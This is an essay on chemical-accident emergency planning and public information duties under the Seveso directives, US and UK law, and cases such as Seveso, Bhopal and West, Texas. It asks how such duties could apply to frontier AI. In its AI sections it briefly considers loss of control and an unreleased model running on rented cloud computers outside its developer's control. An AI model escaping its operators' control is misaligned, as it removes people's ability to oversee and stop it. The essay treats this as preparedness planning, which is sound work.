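# Chemical-accident emergency planning and public information duties as templates for AI

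## What off-site duties require of a chemical site

Off-site duties are the parts of chemical-safety law that protect people beyond the factory fence. A company must tell a public authority which dangerous substances it holds, and the authority must plan for accidents with effects beyond the site. Neighbouring sites must share information about accidents that could spread, and someone must tell residents about the danger and how to respond. The European Union sets them out in the Seveso III Directive (*Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2012), and the United States and the United Kingdom have their own versions. These duties are also a possible model for advanced AI, because a failure inside one AI company could harm people with no connection to it.

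Much of this law goes back to two accidents in which the people living next to a plant did not know what was inside it.

### Seveso, 1976

On 10 July 1976, a safety disc burst on a reactor at the ICMESA chemical works in Meda, north of Milan. The release lasted about twenty minutes, according to *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*, a case study by HSE, the British safety regulator. The cloud carried dioxin, which many people then believed to be one of the most toxic chemicals ever made. *Seveso*, by De Marchi, Funtowicz and Ravetz, describes how it contaminated a densely populated strip about six kilometres long and one kilometre wide. The accident was named after Seveso, the worst-hit town. The factory had stood in Meda for thirty years. Residents had occasionally complained about the smell, but neither they nor the local and regional authorities suspected that the factory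 was dangerous, and they knew little about what it made or how.

The response was slow. On Sunday the managers told local officials that a cloud of herbicide had escaped and asked them to warn the population. On Monday neighbours heard that they should not eat vegetables from their gardens. By Wednesday children had skin symptoms and small animals were dying. That day, by the parent group's account, its technical staff told the ICMESA management that the samples contained dioxin. The company first admitted this to local authorities on 19 July. The mayor of Seveso learned of it a day later from a television journalist, and officials kept the news from a meeting in the town hall that evening. Local authorities and soldiers did not move the first 225 people out until 26 July, sixteen days after the release.

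An international committee reported in 1984 finding 193 cases of chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease, and no other effects on human health. Evidence of wider harm was still inconclusive when De Marchi and colleagues wrote in the 1990s.

In *A moral paradox*, the later part of their chapter, De Marchi and colleagues ask whether a duty to inform would have changed much, by imagining that the rules Europe adopted after the accident had already been in force. They expect that officials would have named dioxin without the ten-day delay and evacuated people sooner, but doubt that there would have been less fear, or less stigma on the town and its products. ICMESA's owners accepted blame and offered compensation quickly, which on this account let the town recover. But if the firm had filed all its reports and met all its obligations, its lawyers might have told it to admit nothing. De Marchi and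 colleagues acknowledge that this is a thought experiment, but the worry that firms could use compliance as a defence applies to any disclosure regime.

### Bhopal, 1984

On the night of 2 to 3 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Nobody knows how many people died. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014) gives an official toll of 3,787 and cites other figures between 5,000 and 25,000.

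According to the ministry's timeline, the plant alarm sounded at half past midnight and the police logged the first telephone calls at about two. The public siren did not go off until around half past two, when almost all the gas was already in the air. Neither the company nor the local authorities had adopted an emergency or evacuation plan, and nobody had told residents how toxic the substance was.

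At Bhopal, the police told people to run. Shrivastava writes in *Long-term recovery from the Bhopal crisis* that many of those who ran inhaled large amounts of gas and died, although lying on the floor indoors with a wet cloth over the face would have protected them effectively. The French ministry is more cautious, citing an estimate that a wet cloth "might have been enough to save many lives". Doctors had no data on the poison either and could treat only the symptoms.

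Italian officials had not suspected the plant at Seveso. In Bhopal, the local government knew of safety problems but held back because it feared losing a large employer, according to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005). But Shrivastava lists the government's failure to identify the hazard among the causes, so it is unclear how much officials understood. If Broughton is right, telling the authority does not ensure that residents are told, and the law needs a separate duty to inform them.

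Two weeks later, the authorities set about neutralising the chemical left in the tanks. This time they told the public, made gas masks available and had ambulances standing by, but about 200,000 people still fled the city. A plausible explanation is that safety advice works badly once people have stopped trusting whoever gives it, which would be a reason to give it before an accident.

### From the 1982 directive to Seveso III

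European governments began discussing common rules after an explosion at Flixborough, England, in 1974, before the Seveso accident. At the time, each country had its own rules, and some did not require safety reports from hazardous plants. The Council of Ministers adopted the first Seveso Directive in June 1982. The directive served trade as well as safety, because common rules stopped companies from gaining an advantage by operating where regulation was weakest.

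Under that directive, each member state had to set up a competent authority, the public body that receives operators' information and enforces the rules, and ensure that off-site emergency plans existed. Article 8 also required that people whom a major accident could affect be told about the safety measures and how to behave if one happened. De Marchi and colleagues call this the first time that European safety law took account of people outside the plant, and they report strong resistance and long delays in carrying it out. They also consider the duty limited because it followed the principle of "need to know", under which the authorities decide what the public needs, rather than the American "right to know", which belongs to the citizen.

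A 1987 amendment lowered some of the quantities that brought a site under the rules. In 1988 the Council rewrote Article 8 so that information had to be publicly available as well as sent out, and had to be repeated periodically and updated where necessary.

Seveso II replaced the original directive in 1996. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on the control of major-accident hazards* (1994) explains that the old law relied partly on a list of types of industrial activity, so a dangerous plant of an unlisted type could escape regulation. The main change the Commission proposed was to apply the law according to the quantities of dangerous substances at a site, with two thresholds for each substance. Today's tiers come from these thresholds. A site above the lower threshold is a lower-tier establishment, and one above the higher threshold is an upper-tier establishment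 with heavier duties. An establishment is the whole area under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present, including offices and jetties.

Seveso III, the 2012 version, changed less. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) says the main reason for it was a new EU system for classifying chemicals, and that the existing rules, which covered around 10,000 establishments, were broadly fit for purpose. According to Seveso III's opening recitals, Seveso II made accidents rarer and less harmful, yet the rate of major accidents "has remained stable". Both statements can be true if the rate would otherwise have risen, but the recitals give no figures to show that it would have.

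The United States adopted similar duties soon after Bhopal, when Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986. The act created local emergency planning committees and gave the public access to companies' chemical inventories. A decade later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the rules of its Risk Management Program. Facilities that hold listed substances above a threshold must estimate how far a worst-case release would reach and file a plan with the agency. In Great Britain, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) implement the Seveso duties. The current version dates from 2015 and remained in force after Brexit.

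### Who does what, and for which sites

Seveso III sets out a sequence in which most steps use the product of an earlier one.

| Step | Who acts | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the authority of the site and its substances (Article 7) | Operator | Both |
| Supply a safety report, and the information needed for the external emergency plan (Articles 10 and 12) | Operator | Upper |
| Write the external emergency plan (Article 12) | Authority that the member state designates | Upper |
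| Identify sites where one accident could set off or worsen another, and exchange information (Article 9) | Competent authority identifies; operators exchange | Both |
| Inform residents (Article 14) | Whomever the member state makes responsible | Both, with fuller information for upper |
| Review and test the plans at least every three years (Article 12) | Operator for the internal plan, authority for the external | Upper |
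| Put the plans into effect (Article 12) | Operator and, if necessary, the competent authority | Upper |

The scheme centres on two emergency plans. The operator writes an internal plan for action inside the establishment, and must consult its staff, including long-term subcontractors. A public authority writes an external plan for action outside the establishment, after giving the public concerned an early chance to comment. The work is divided this way because the operator understands its tanks and processes, while public authorities have the police, the ambulances and the roads. The authority cannot start properly until it has the operator's information, so the operator first provides a safety report describing the substances, the possible accident scenarios and the measures against them.

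Article 12 as worded lets a new site run for a while without an external plan, unless national law is stricter. The operator must supply the planning information a reasonable time before the site starts up, but the authority then has two years to finish the plan (the Commission had proposed twelve months). The competent authority may also decide, with reasons, that the safety report shows no need for an external plan. People who live beside a lower-tier establishment get information about it, but the directive does not require an external plan for them.

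The emergency plans take effect without delay when a major accident occurs, or when an uncontrolled event "could reasonably be expected to lead to" one, so an operator that has lost control of a reactor cannot lawfully wait to see whether gas reaches the street. Once a major accident has happened, the operator must also inform the competent authority immediately and give it the information it needs to judge the effects on people and the environment. If Bhopal had had such rules and a plan, the plant alarm at half past midnight would have been the signal to warn the city.

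### What the duties assume about the hazard

These duties all assume that the hazard is at a fixed location. The notification under Article 7 of the European Union directive begins with the operator's name and the full address of the establishment, and an establishment's tier depends on the quantity of a substance present there. The scheme mostly excludes dangerous substances in transit. The Commission's 1994 draft excluded transport by road, rail, water and air outside the establishment, as well as pipelines, and its 2010 proposal kept the existing exclusions with small changes.

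Planners also assume that harm weakens with distance, since otherwise there would be no sensible place to stop planning. At Bhopal, exposure did fall more or less with distance from the plant, according to *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1*, a paper on how the body senses irritants. A later model that included wind and weather put concentrations above 25 parts per million in the worst areas and below 1 in the mildly affected ones. Wind strongly affects where a chemical spreads, which is why the contaminated ground at Seveso was a long strip and not a circle. Even with chemicals, distance from the plant does not always protect people, since seriously contaminated material from Seveso left Italy for disposal, amid confusion and scandal.

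The remaining assumption is that people nearby can do something useful in time. At Bhopal the useful action required only a cloth and some water, but people had to know it beforehand because the gas arrived before the siren. At Seveso people had days to stop eating from their gardens and to leave, provided somebody told them why. A duty to inform residents is useful only if there is such an instruction to give.

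Each of these assumptions fits advanced AI less well. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has a copy of the weights can run it. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models, which the developer cannot recall. Frontier developers have offices, and their largest data centres are as easy to find on a map as a refinery, but a copy of the weights can run elsewhere. A person on another continent may be as exposed to a failure as one who lives across the road. The most serious failure that planners consider is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. It is far from clear what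 an ordinary household should do in that event, or how long it would have to do it.

The off-site duties depend, to different degrees, on the hazard having a fixed address, harm fading with distance and the people at risk being able to do something useful. The first two conditions do not hold for AI, and the third may not. Notification depends more on an identifiable company than on a place, and frontier developers are identifiable. The external plan looks much harder to carry over, because planners have to know whom they are planning for.

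## Drawing the boundary of who could be harmed

To work out whom to plan for, planners at a chemical site choose an accident and a level of harm, calculate the distance at which the effects fall to that level, and count the people who live within it. The area inside that distance is the planning zone. Other planners could reasonably make different choices at each step, and those choices can change the count a great deal.

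### From a release to a number of people

The American method is simple enough to do by hand. EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009) defines the worst case as the failure of a single vessel or pipe that releases the largest quantity and causes harm at the greatest distance. The guidance measures that distance to an "endpoint", the level below which a short exposure no longer causes serious injury. For explosions, the endpoint is a blast pressure of 1 pound per square inch (psi) above normal. For fires, it is heat that could cause second-degree burns in 40 seconds. Each toxic substance has its own endpoint concentration.

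The easiest case is a vapour cloud explosion, in which escaped flammable gas mixes with air and ignites. The technical appendices, EPA (1999), give this formula:

D = 17 × (0.1 × W × Hc / Hc_TNT)^(1/3)

D is the distance in metres at which the blast pressure falls to 1 psi, and W is the weight of the gas in kilograms. Hc is the energy a kilogram of the gas releases when it burns, and Hc_TNT is the energy a kilogram of TNT releases. The formula converts the gas to an equivalent weight of TNT. The factor of 0.1 comes from assuming that a tenth of the gas takes part in the explosion, and 17 is a constant for damage at 1 psi.

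For a tank holding ten tonnes of propane, the calculation uses a tenth of the gas, or one tonne. Propane releases 46,333 kilojoules per kilogram, about 9.9 times TNT's 4,680, so one tonne of propane has the energy of about 9,900 kilograms of TNT. The cube root of 9,900 is about 21.5, and multiplying that by 17 gives a distance of roughly 365 metres.

With a hundred times as much propane, the distance grows only about 4.6 times, to 1.7 kilometres, because it rises with the cube root of the quantity. The number of people grows faster than the distance, since the zone's area depends on the square of its radius. In a district with 3,000 residents per square kilometre, the zone around the ten-tonne tank would hold about 1,300 people and the zone around a thousand tonnes about 27,000, some 21 times as many. If the formula held at such sizes, a zone ten miles in radius would take more than 800,000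 tonnes of propane.

Most facilities must also analyse a more likely accident, which EPA calls an alternative scenario. For propane stored under pressure, the company may assume that about three-quarters of the tank's contents enter the cloud and that 3 percent of the cloud, instead of 10 percent, takes part in the explosion. EPA considers 3 percent more representative of past explosions. The zone around the ten-tonne tank then extends about 223 metres and contains about 470 residents, little more than a third as many as before, although the tank and the harm level are the same.

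Toxic clouds are harder to predict. In one of EPA's examples, a tank in a city leaks 500 pounds of chlorine a minute. EPA's table puts the edge of the zone at 0.4 miles, while two other computer models put it at 3.0 and 3.2 miles on the same assumptions. A zone that reaches eight times as far covers 64 times the area. EPA expects its simple methods to overestimate distances in general, but here they gave by far the shortest distance. It considers all the results rough estimates, and those beyond about 6 to 10 miles very coarse because almost no measurements exist at long range. It still finds the results useful for comparison, such as when a local committee has to decide which of several plants needs attention first.

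The count of people is rough too. A company may use census figures, and where the circle cuts through a census tract, it may assume that residents are spread evenly across the tract. It must note whether schools, hospitals or workplaces lie inside the circle, but need not estimate how likely or how severe the harm to them would be. The zone is a circle because nobody knows in advance which way the wind will blow, so most people inside it would escape any one toxic release. At Seveso, a circle reaching as far as the contaminated strip would have covered nearly nineteen times the strip's area. The method is also a poor guide to slow poisoning of the kind residents feared at Seveso, because the endpoints are for short exposures.

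Chemical planning zones are therefore conventions, but they are good enough for deciding who gets a warning and who has to prepare. It would be unfair to reject a planning zone for AI because it was no more precise than the chemical ones.

### Fixed rings and calculated rings

American regulators set standard distances for all large nuclear plants. Federal rules generally put two zones around a plant that produces more than 250 megawatts of heat, according to the copy on CustomsMobile, a site that tracks federal regulations. The first extends about 10 miles from the plant and covers exposure to the radioactive plume, while the second extends about 50 miles and covers contaminated food and water. The official text in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, requires a means of giving people within the 10-mile zone early notification and clear instructions.

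One plant has two boundaries because people at different distances need different protective actions, the steps that reduce harm once an incident has begun. Someone three miles away may have to shelter or leave, while someone forty miles away mostly needs to know whether milk is safe to drink.

A fixed ring is easy to draw, and an operator cannot negotiate a smaller one. But it treats a 300-megawatt plant much like a 3,000-megawatt one, which makes little sense for reactors that hold less radioactive material and release it more slowly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) gives such reactors the option of a plume zone scaled to the hazard, provided they produce no more than 1,000 megawatts of heat. According to the trade publication GlobalSpec, the zone must cover the area where a member of the public would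 receive more than 10 millisieverts of radiation in the 96 hours after a release. This is close to the chemical method, but it uses a radiation dose instead of a blast pressure.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took thirty years to make this change. In 1993 it decided that it was too early to settle emergency planning for advanced reactors, but told its staff to stay open to simpler requirements for designs with greater safety margins. It says one benefit of the 2023 rule is that fewer companies will need to ask for exemptions.

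Regulators may shrink the zones further. In 2026 the Commission proposed a separate licensing route for microreactors. Applicants would have to meet a limit of 1 rem at the site boundary under accident conditions, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. One rem is 10 millisieverts, so by the 2023 test such a reactor might need no plume zone beyond the site boundary. A wider proposal in July 2026 also covers emergency preparedness. The Commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, promised to remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

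A smaller zone may be appropriate for a safer reactor. But a calculated zone is only as reliable as the accident model behind it, and the applicant benefits if the zone is small. Frontier AI developers would have the same incentive if they estimated the reach of their own failures, and regulators would have much less physics to check those estimates against.

### Who is exposed to an AI incident

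The chemical and nuclear methods both use the quantity of something dangerous to set a distance. Neither quantity nor distance has an obvious counterpart in AI. The size of a model does not determine how far a failure spreads, and living far from the developer does not protect people. People are exposed through some kind of connection, such as an account with the developer, reliance on a hospital or a bank, or contact with an infected person. Treating these connections separately helps because different organisations hold the records for each.

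People who use a model directly are probably the largest group anyone could list, and the easiest to list. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that more than 800 million people used its chatbot, ChatGPT, every week. That figure is the company's own and a year old, but it shows the scale. By comparison, EPA's tables stop at 25 miles, and a circle of that radius with 10,000 residents per square mile would hold fewer than 20 million people.

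The company that runs a chatbot has account and payment records for many of its users, and usually knows roughly which country they are in. It can also show a warning to everyone who logs in, which no chemical operator can do. A public authority could ask the company for the number of users in its territory and a tested way of reaching them, without needing their names.

Such a list has gaps. Some people use chatbots without an account. Other companies build products on a developer's model, and the developer knows those companies but not their customers. For open-weight models there is no list, because one download may serve a single hobbyist or a business with a million customers.

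A list of a model's users is a poor guide to who could be seriously harmed. It would help if the model gave dangerous medical advice or exposed private conversations, but much less in a loss of control, which could hurt people who have never used the model.

The next group is people who depend on a service that a model runs or attacks. They may not know that AI is involved. The developer cannot list them, but the service's operator can. Hospitals have patient records, banks have records of account holders, and water companies have the addresses they supply. Planners can also draw the boundary of a water company's supply area on a map.

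If a service runs on a model, a contract usually connects the service's operator to the model's developer. Somebody could combine the developer's customer list with operators' purchasing records to see which services would fail together, although these records may miss a model hidden inside a supplier's software. This would require a register of dependencies, which would look little like a planning zone but serve some of the same purposes. If a model attacks a service, there may be no contract or other earlier connection between them. Planners can still list the services whose loss would hurt people soonest, because that doesn't depend on the attacker.

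Finally, an AI incident can have physical consequences. Suppose a failure in an AI system causes a gas leak at a refinery. The people at risk are the refinery's neighbours, and if the site is an upper-tier establishment, the authorities should normally already have an external emergency plan for them. The gas will spread the same way whatever caused the leak, so the existing zone needs no change for this kind of incident, though the authorities may want to consider whether AI makes the accident more likely.

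If someone used a model to help make a pathogen, the people at risk would be the contacts of infected people, and then the contacts of those contacts. Nobody could list them by name in advance. Health authorities can use census data and health records to estimate how many people might fall ill, and can trace contacts once there are cases. But infection does not weaken with distance as a blast does, and one passenger can carry it to another continent in a day.

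| Who is exposed | Who could list them in advance | From what records | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use a model | The company that offers it | Accounts, payments, business customers | Users without accounts, customers of other companies' products, open-weight copies |
| People who depend on a service that a model runs or attacks | The operator of the service | Patient, customer and supply records | Models hidden in suppliers' software, unexpected targets |
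| People near a hazardous site that an AI failure could damage | The site's operator and the local authority | Existing planning zones, census data | Sites without an external plan |
| People whom a pathogen could reach | Nobody by name; health authorities by number | Census data, health records | Spread through contact, including across borders |

### Whether global exposure defeats planning

The case against off-site planning for AI is that a planning zone is useful only if it leaves most people out. If an AI failure could reach anyone, the zone would be the whole world, which would not help planners decide whom to warn first or where to send help. No public authority has power over the whole world, either.

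This is a good argument against drawing a boundary around a developer's offices, but a much weaker one against planning in general, because it assumes that one hazard must have one boundary. A large American nuclear plant already has two, one for exposure to the plume and one for contaminated food and water. An AI plan could likewise use a water company's supply area for one kind of harm, the hospital sector for another and a national border for a third.

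Planners could keep the chemical method for a single service if they replaced distance with time. Suppose a water company supplies 400,000 people, holds a day's worth of treated water, and uses an AI system to control its treatment works. The scenario is a shutdown of the AI system without warning, and the harm level is a home with no safe tap water. If staff can run the works by hand within eight hours, the stored water lasts until then and almost nobody goes without. If they need three days, all 400,000 people lose safe tap water, and the local authority has to plan for bottled water and for patients on home dialysis. The company and the authority can work this out without knowing which model will fail or why.

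Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that government officials can define the responses they would need across many possible futures, even though nobody can reliably rank the risks. One of their examples is an unreleased model that ends up running on rented cloud computers outside its developer's control. Officials don't need a list of victims to work out in advance who would detect this, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. The paper's pilot study is small, but this part of the argument does not depend on its ratings.

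Planning for each service separately works less well when many services rely on the same model. A chemical emergency plan can rely on help from outside the zone, such as ambulances from the next county and beds in the next town. If a model fails on the same morning in every hospital that uses it, the next town has the same problem. Each hospital may have a sensible plan, but all the plans may rely on the same agency nurses. Only someone looking at the whole sector would notice this, and no individual operator is in a position to do that. The worry about global exposure is partly right here, but more because too many people need help at once than because planners cannot identify them.

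A pathogen is the hardest case because the exposed population could be everyone. Governments already plan for pandemics without knowing who will catch the disease, but their record is not encouraging. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, which in their view made the response to COVID-19 ineffective. If they are right, the planners' mistake was to prepare for the wrong disease, and a shorter list of exposed people would not have corrected it.

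For harm of this kind, the most practical boundary is probably a country's border. A health ministry can act for everyone inside that border wherever the harm began, and does not need to know which of them used the model. But it may not get an early warning if the developer is in another country, because it will then depend on someone abroad to tell it that something has gone wrong.

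## How an external emergency plan is made and tested

Authorities use a planning zone to identify the people an accident could reach, and the external emergency plan sets out who will do what for them. Article 12 of the Seveso III Directive covers how authorities prepare and test the plan, and Annex IV lists what it must contain. European governments report on this work every few years. Nearly every site that needs a plan now has one, but their figures suggest that in 2022 about a third of upper-tier sites had not had their plans tested for more than three years.

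### From the operator's information to a finished plan

Under Article 12 of the European Union directive, the operator of a new upper-tier establishment must supply the planning information before start-up. If an operator plans changes that will bring an existing site into the upper tier, it must supply the information before making those changes. Operators whose sites come under the rules in some other way, for example because regulators reclassify a substance, have two years to supply it.

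The authority has two years to write the external plan, starting from the day it receives the operator's information. The operator of a reclassified site has two years to supply that information, so the site could lawfully operate for four years without an external plan. If the operator sends nothing, the authority's deadline never starts.

In Great Britain, local authorities draft the external emergency plan, while the safety and environmental regulators enforce the rest of the rules. This makes sense because the work is largely organising police, ambulances and rest centres, but the people drafting the plan may know little about the chemicals.

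The public has the right to comment on new plans and on substantial changes to existing ones. Residents are unlikely to improve the gas calculations, but they may know that the only road out floods in winter. Article 12 does not oblige the authority to act on their comments.

It also leaves open who pays. In Great Britain, COMAH allows the local authority to charge the operator for preparing, reviewing and testing the plan, including the cost of bringing the emergency services into a test. The charge cannot exceed the authority's reasonable costs, and the authority must give the operator a detailed statement of the work. Without such a rule, a council with a refinery in its area would have to weigh each test against its other spending, and local taxpayers would pay costs created by the refinery. But an operator who pays for a test has a reason to argue for a cheaper one.

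### What goes into the plan

Under Article 12 of the European Union directive, emergency plans should aim to contain the incident, protect people and the environment from its effects, inform the public and the services concerned, and provide for cleanup afterwards. Annex IV turns these four aims into seven entries for the external plan and seven for the operator's internal plan. Most of the external entries have a counterpart in the internal plan.

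| The external plan must cover | The operator's internal plan must cover |
|---|---|
| Who may set the plan in motion, and who takes charge off the site | Who may start emergency procedures, who takes charge on the site, and who liaises with the authority |
| How the authority receives early warnings, raises the alert and calls people out | How the operator warns the authority, what the first message contains, and how details follow |
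| How to coordinate the resources the plan needs | Staff training, coordinated with outside emergency services where appropriate |
| Help with action on the site | Action to control foreseeable events, with the equipment and resources available |
| Action off the site, for the scenarios in the safety report and possible domino effects | Help with action off the site |
| Telling the public and neighbouring sites about the accident and what to do | Warning people on the site, and what they should do |
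| Informing other member states' emergency services if effects could cross a border | No counterpart |

Suppose a pipe fails at an ammonia store at three in the morning. The shift manager can start the internal plan at once, because Annex IV lets the plan name a position instead of a person who may be asleep. She rings the authority's duty officer and reports the details that the company and the authority agreed in advance she would give, such as the substance and the wind direction. She promises the rest when she has it. The duty officer can start the external plan without first finding a more senior official. Police close the roads, and a siren tells residents to go indoors. Someone from the company meets the fire crew at the gate with a site map.

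These steps are not technically difficult, but each depends on an earlier agreement. For example, if the duty officer's number has changed and nobody told the company, the arrangement fails at the first telephone call, and reading the written plan would not reveal the fault beforehand.

Several of these entries would also make sense in a plan for a frontier AI developer. A government could name the official who takes charge, agree on the content of a first warning and list the specialists it would call. Off-site action is harder to specify, because chemical planners take their scenarios from the operator's safety report. Planners for AI would need a trustworthy equivalent from the developer.

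### Reviews, tests and exemptions

The review, due at least every three years, must consider changes at the site and in the emergency services, new technical knowledge, and lessons about responding to major accidents. A plan can therefore go out of date even if nothing changes at the site, for instance because the nearest fire station has closed.

Article 12 does not define what counts as a test. A full exercise with evacuated streets would count, and so presumably would a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an invented emergency. A tabletop exercise can show that two agencies each expect the other to close a road, but not how long closing it takes. Statistics on testing count both kinds of exercise the same way, so they are a weak guide to preparedness.

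Competent authorities exempt some sites from having an external plan. The European Commission's *Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) reports that the most common reason is that an accident would not have effects beyond the site boundary or would not endanger health and the environment. Other reasons authorities have given are that nothing vulnerable is nearby or that dangerous substances are not always on the site.

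An external plan would be a waste of effort for a remote depot whose worst fire would damage only its own car park. Having no vulnerable neighbours is a weaker reason for an exemption, because a developer could later build houses nearby and Article 12 sets no date for reconsidering the decision. The decision also rests on the safety report, which is written by the operator, who may prefer to have no plan.

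### How many plans exist, and how many have had a test

In 2014, 407 upper-tier establishments, or 8 percent of the total, had neither an external plan nor an exemption, according to the European Commission's *Report on the application in the Member States of Directive 96/82/EC* (2017). The share has since fallen to 4 percent, and the Commission thinks some of the remaining cases may be reporting mistakes. The published figures for testing also seem to show steady progress.

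| Reporting period | Upper-tier sites with neither a plan nor an exemption | Plans tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | – | 60% |
| 2009–2011 | 7% | 73% |
| 2012–2014 | 8% | 75% |
| 2015–2018 | 5% | 77% |
| 2019–2022, as published | 4% | 79% |
| 2019–2022, weighted by number of sites | about 2% | about 67% |

The last row is a recalculation. The European Commission reported in 2025 that 21 percent of existing plans had not been tested for three years. That figure matches a simple average of the 27 national percentages, which gives Malta, with seven upper-tier sites, the same weight as Germany, with 1,172. Weighting each country by its number of upper-tier sites lowers the tested share from 79 percent to about 67 percent. The 77 percent for the previous period was already a share of all sites, so testing fell by about ten percentage points, although the headline figures show a small rise.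 The Commission's text also describes a drop.

The later testing figures exclude the United Kingdom, which had tested almost all its plans, because it left the EU in January 2020. This accounts for about two of the ten points. The national percentages also appear to be shares of all upper-tier sites, so some sites that lawfully have no plan may count as untested. Even so, the true figure is unlikely to be anywhere near 79 percent.

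Testing rates vary widely between countries. Belgium, Hungary and Romania reported testing every plan, while Malta tested 33 percent, Italy 25 percent and Portugal 16 percent. Germany, France, Italy and Spain together have 59 percent of the EU's upper-tier sites, and none of the four tested more than 64 percent. Most countries are at or near full compliance with the requirement to have plans, with Greece at 58 percent and Portugal at 71 percent as the main exceptions. Italy, despite its low testing rate, reported a plan or an exemption for every upper-tier site.

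Governments usually blamed the COVID-19 pandemic for untested plans. This is plausible for Germany, where the share of plans left untested rose from 19 to 43 percent. It explains much less in Italy, which had left 63 percent of its plans untested before the pandemic, or in Spain, which had left half. Governments also cited shortages of staff and money and said they were not receiving the information the plans needed.

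Lack of money may be an important reason why some plans go untested. In the United Kingdom, where operators can be made to pay for tests, only 2 of 353 upper-tier sites went without one in the 2015–2018 period. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single country, and Britain may simply have had better-organised local authorities. But cost recovery directly removes lack of funds as an excuse, and a government copying these duties for another industry would be unwise to omit it.

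The earlier report says that one government told the European Commission it could not test its plans because most of its emergency workers were volunteers, which made tests hard to organise. Another government had a single national plan that did not refer to any particular site, and the Commission could not tell how anyone had tested it. That government later produced separate plans for its sites.

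Enforcement is slow and indirect. The Commission can ask a government for an explanation and, if the problem looks structural, consider legal proceedings against that country, but it cannot order a town council to hold an exercise. In 2025 it had six cases open over the directive, all concerning national laws that did not match it. It had still only promised to look into the missing tests.

### The explosion at West, Texas

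On 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, a fertiliser store and distributor in the small town of West, Texas. Volunteer firefighters went to put it out. About twenty minutes after the first emergency call, ammonium nitrate in the building exploded. This common fertiliser can detonate when a fire heats and contaminates it. The explosion killed twelve emergency responders and three members of the public, according to *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion*, the 2016 final report of the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents. The blast also injured more than 260 people and damaged more than 150 buildings off the site.

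The company disclosed 270 tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser in its filing for 2012 under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The act requires companies to send these filings to the state, the local emergency planning committee and the fire department, so local planners were supposed to have the figure.

But the act did not require the committee to plan for an ammonium nitrate explosion. The planning duty applies to a federal list of extremely hazardous substances, which included the ammonia gas that the company also kept but not ammonium nitrate. EPA's Risk Management Program also left out ammonium nitrate. The worst-case scenario that the company had filed with EPA described a release of ammonia, so anyone who used it to prepare for an accident at West would have prepared for a toxic cloud rather than an explosion.

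According to the Chemical Safety Board, the firefighters did not know enough about the danger of detonation to judge whether to stay. Nobody had planned how to fight a fire at that building, and nobody set up a proper command structure when the fire began. Technical guidance on ammonium nitrate fires was limited and contradictory. The Board also criticised the siting of homes and schools so close to the store. In its preliminary findings in 2014, it called the accident preventable and blamed the company and the public agencies that had not recognised the hazard.

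How the fire started is still disputed. The federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives announced in 2016 that somebody had set it deliberately. The dispute has limited bearing on emergency planning, because the fire crew faced the same explosive however the fire started.

The EU's Seveso III directive would probably not have required an external plan at West either. Its upper-tier threshold for ordinary ammonium nitrate fertiliser is 5,000 tonnes, about twenty times what the company reported. Any system that assigns duties by quantity needs a cutoff, and a small store beside a school can fall below it. An AI law that applied only to the largest models would carry the same risk.

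The firefighters lacked a short instruction on when to let the building burn and move everyone back. An inventory in a committee's files is not enough, because somebody has to turn the listed quantities into an instruction and teach it to the people who will answer the call. A tabletop exercise about a fire at the store might have prompted somebody to ask what ammonium nitrate does in a fire, but only if its writer had thought of an explosion.

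### Whether testing improves the response

European accident numbers are far too small to show whether places that had tested their emergency plans fared better than places that had not. Governments reported 62 major accidents to the EU's database between 2019 and 2022. In the incidents reported for those years, the European Commission counts 39 deaths on industrial sites, and one death and 28 injuries outside them. These numbers are reassuring but incomplete, because some investigations were still open.

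The Commission's 2017 report found no evidence that weak planning and inspection in some countries had led to a higher rate of major accidents there. But accident rates are a poor measure of external plans, because the main purpose of these plans is to limit the harm once an accident has begun. A country could neglect every test of its plans and still have few accidents. The neglect would become apparent only when gas reached a town, which has rarely happened.

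Researchers have studied exercises more closely in health care. Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017) reviewed the published studies in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* and found that participants generally gained knowledge of their procedures and confidence in them. Few of the studies followed participants into a real emergency, and confidence is a poor guide to how they would perform, since an exercise that goes too smoothly might make people confident in a bad plan.

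Some of the same researchers later studied health workers who had responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Those who had taken part in exercises beforehand reported feeling better prepared. This is more useful to a planner, but it still relies on self-reports, and staff who attend exercises may have been better prepared anyway. A hospital receiving casualties also has a different task from a council warning residents about chlorine.

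The main reason to test chemical plans is therefore that a test can reveal a wrong telephone number, a missing key or a misunderstanding about who is in charge, and each of these can be fixed cheaply before an accident. That is reason enough to hold tests, but it does not establish how often a government should hold them, or whether a full exercise is worth many times the cost of a tabletop one. The three-year interval in Article 12 looks more like a sensible convention than a research finding.

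## Government emergency plans for AI

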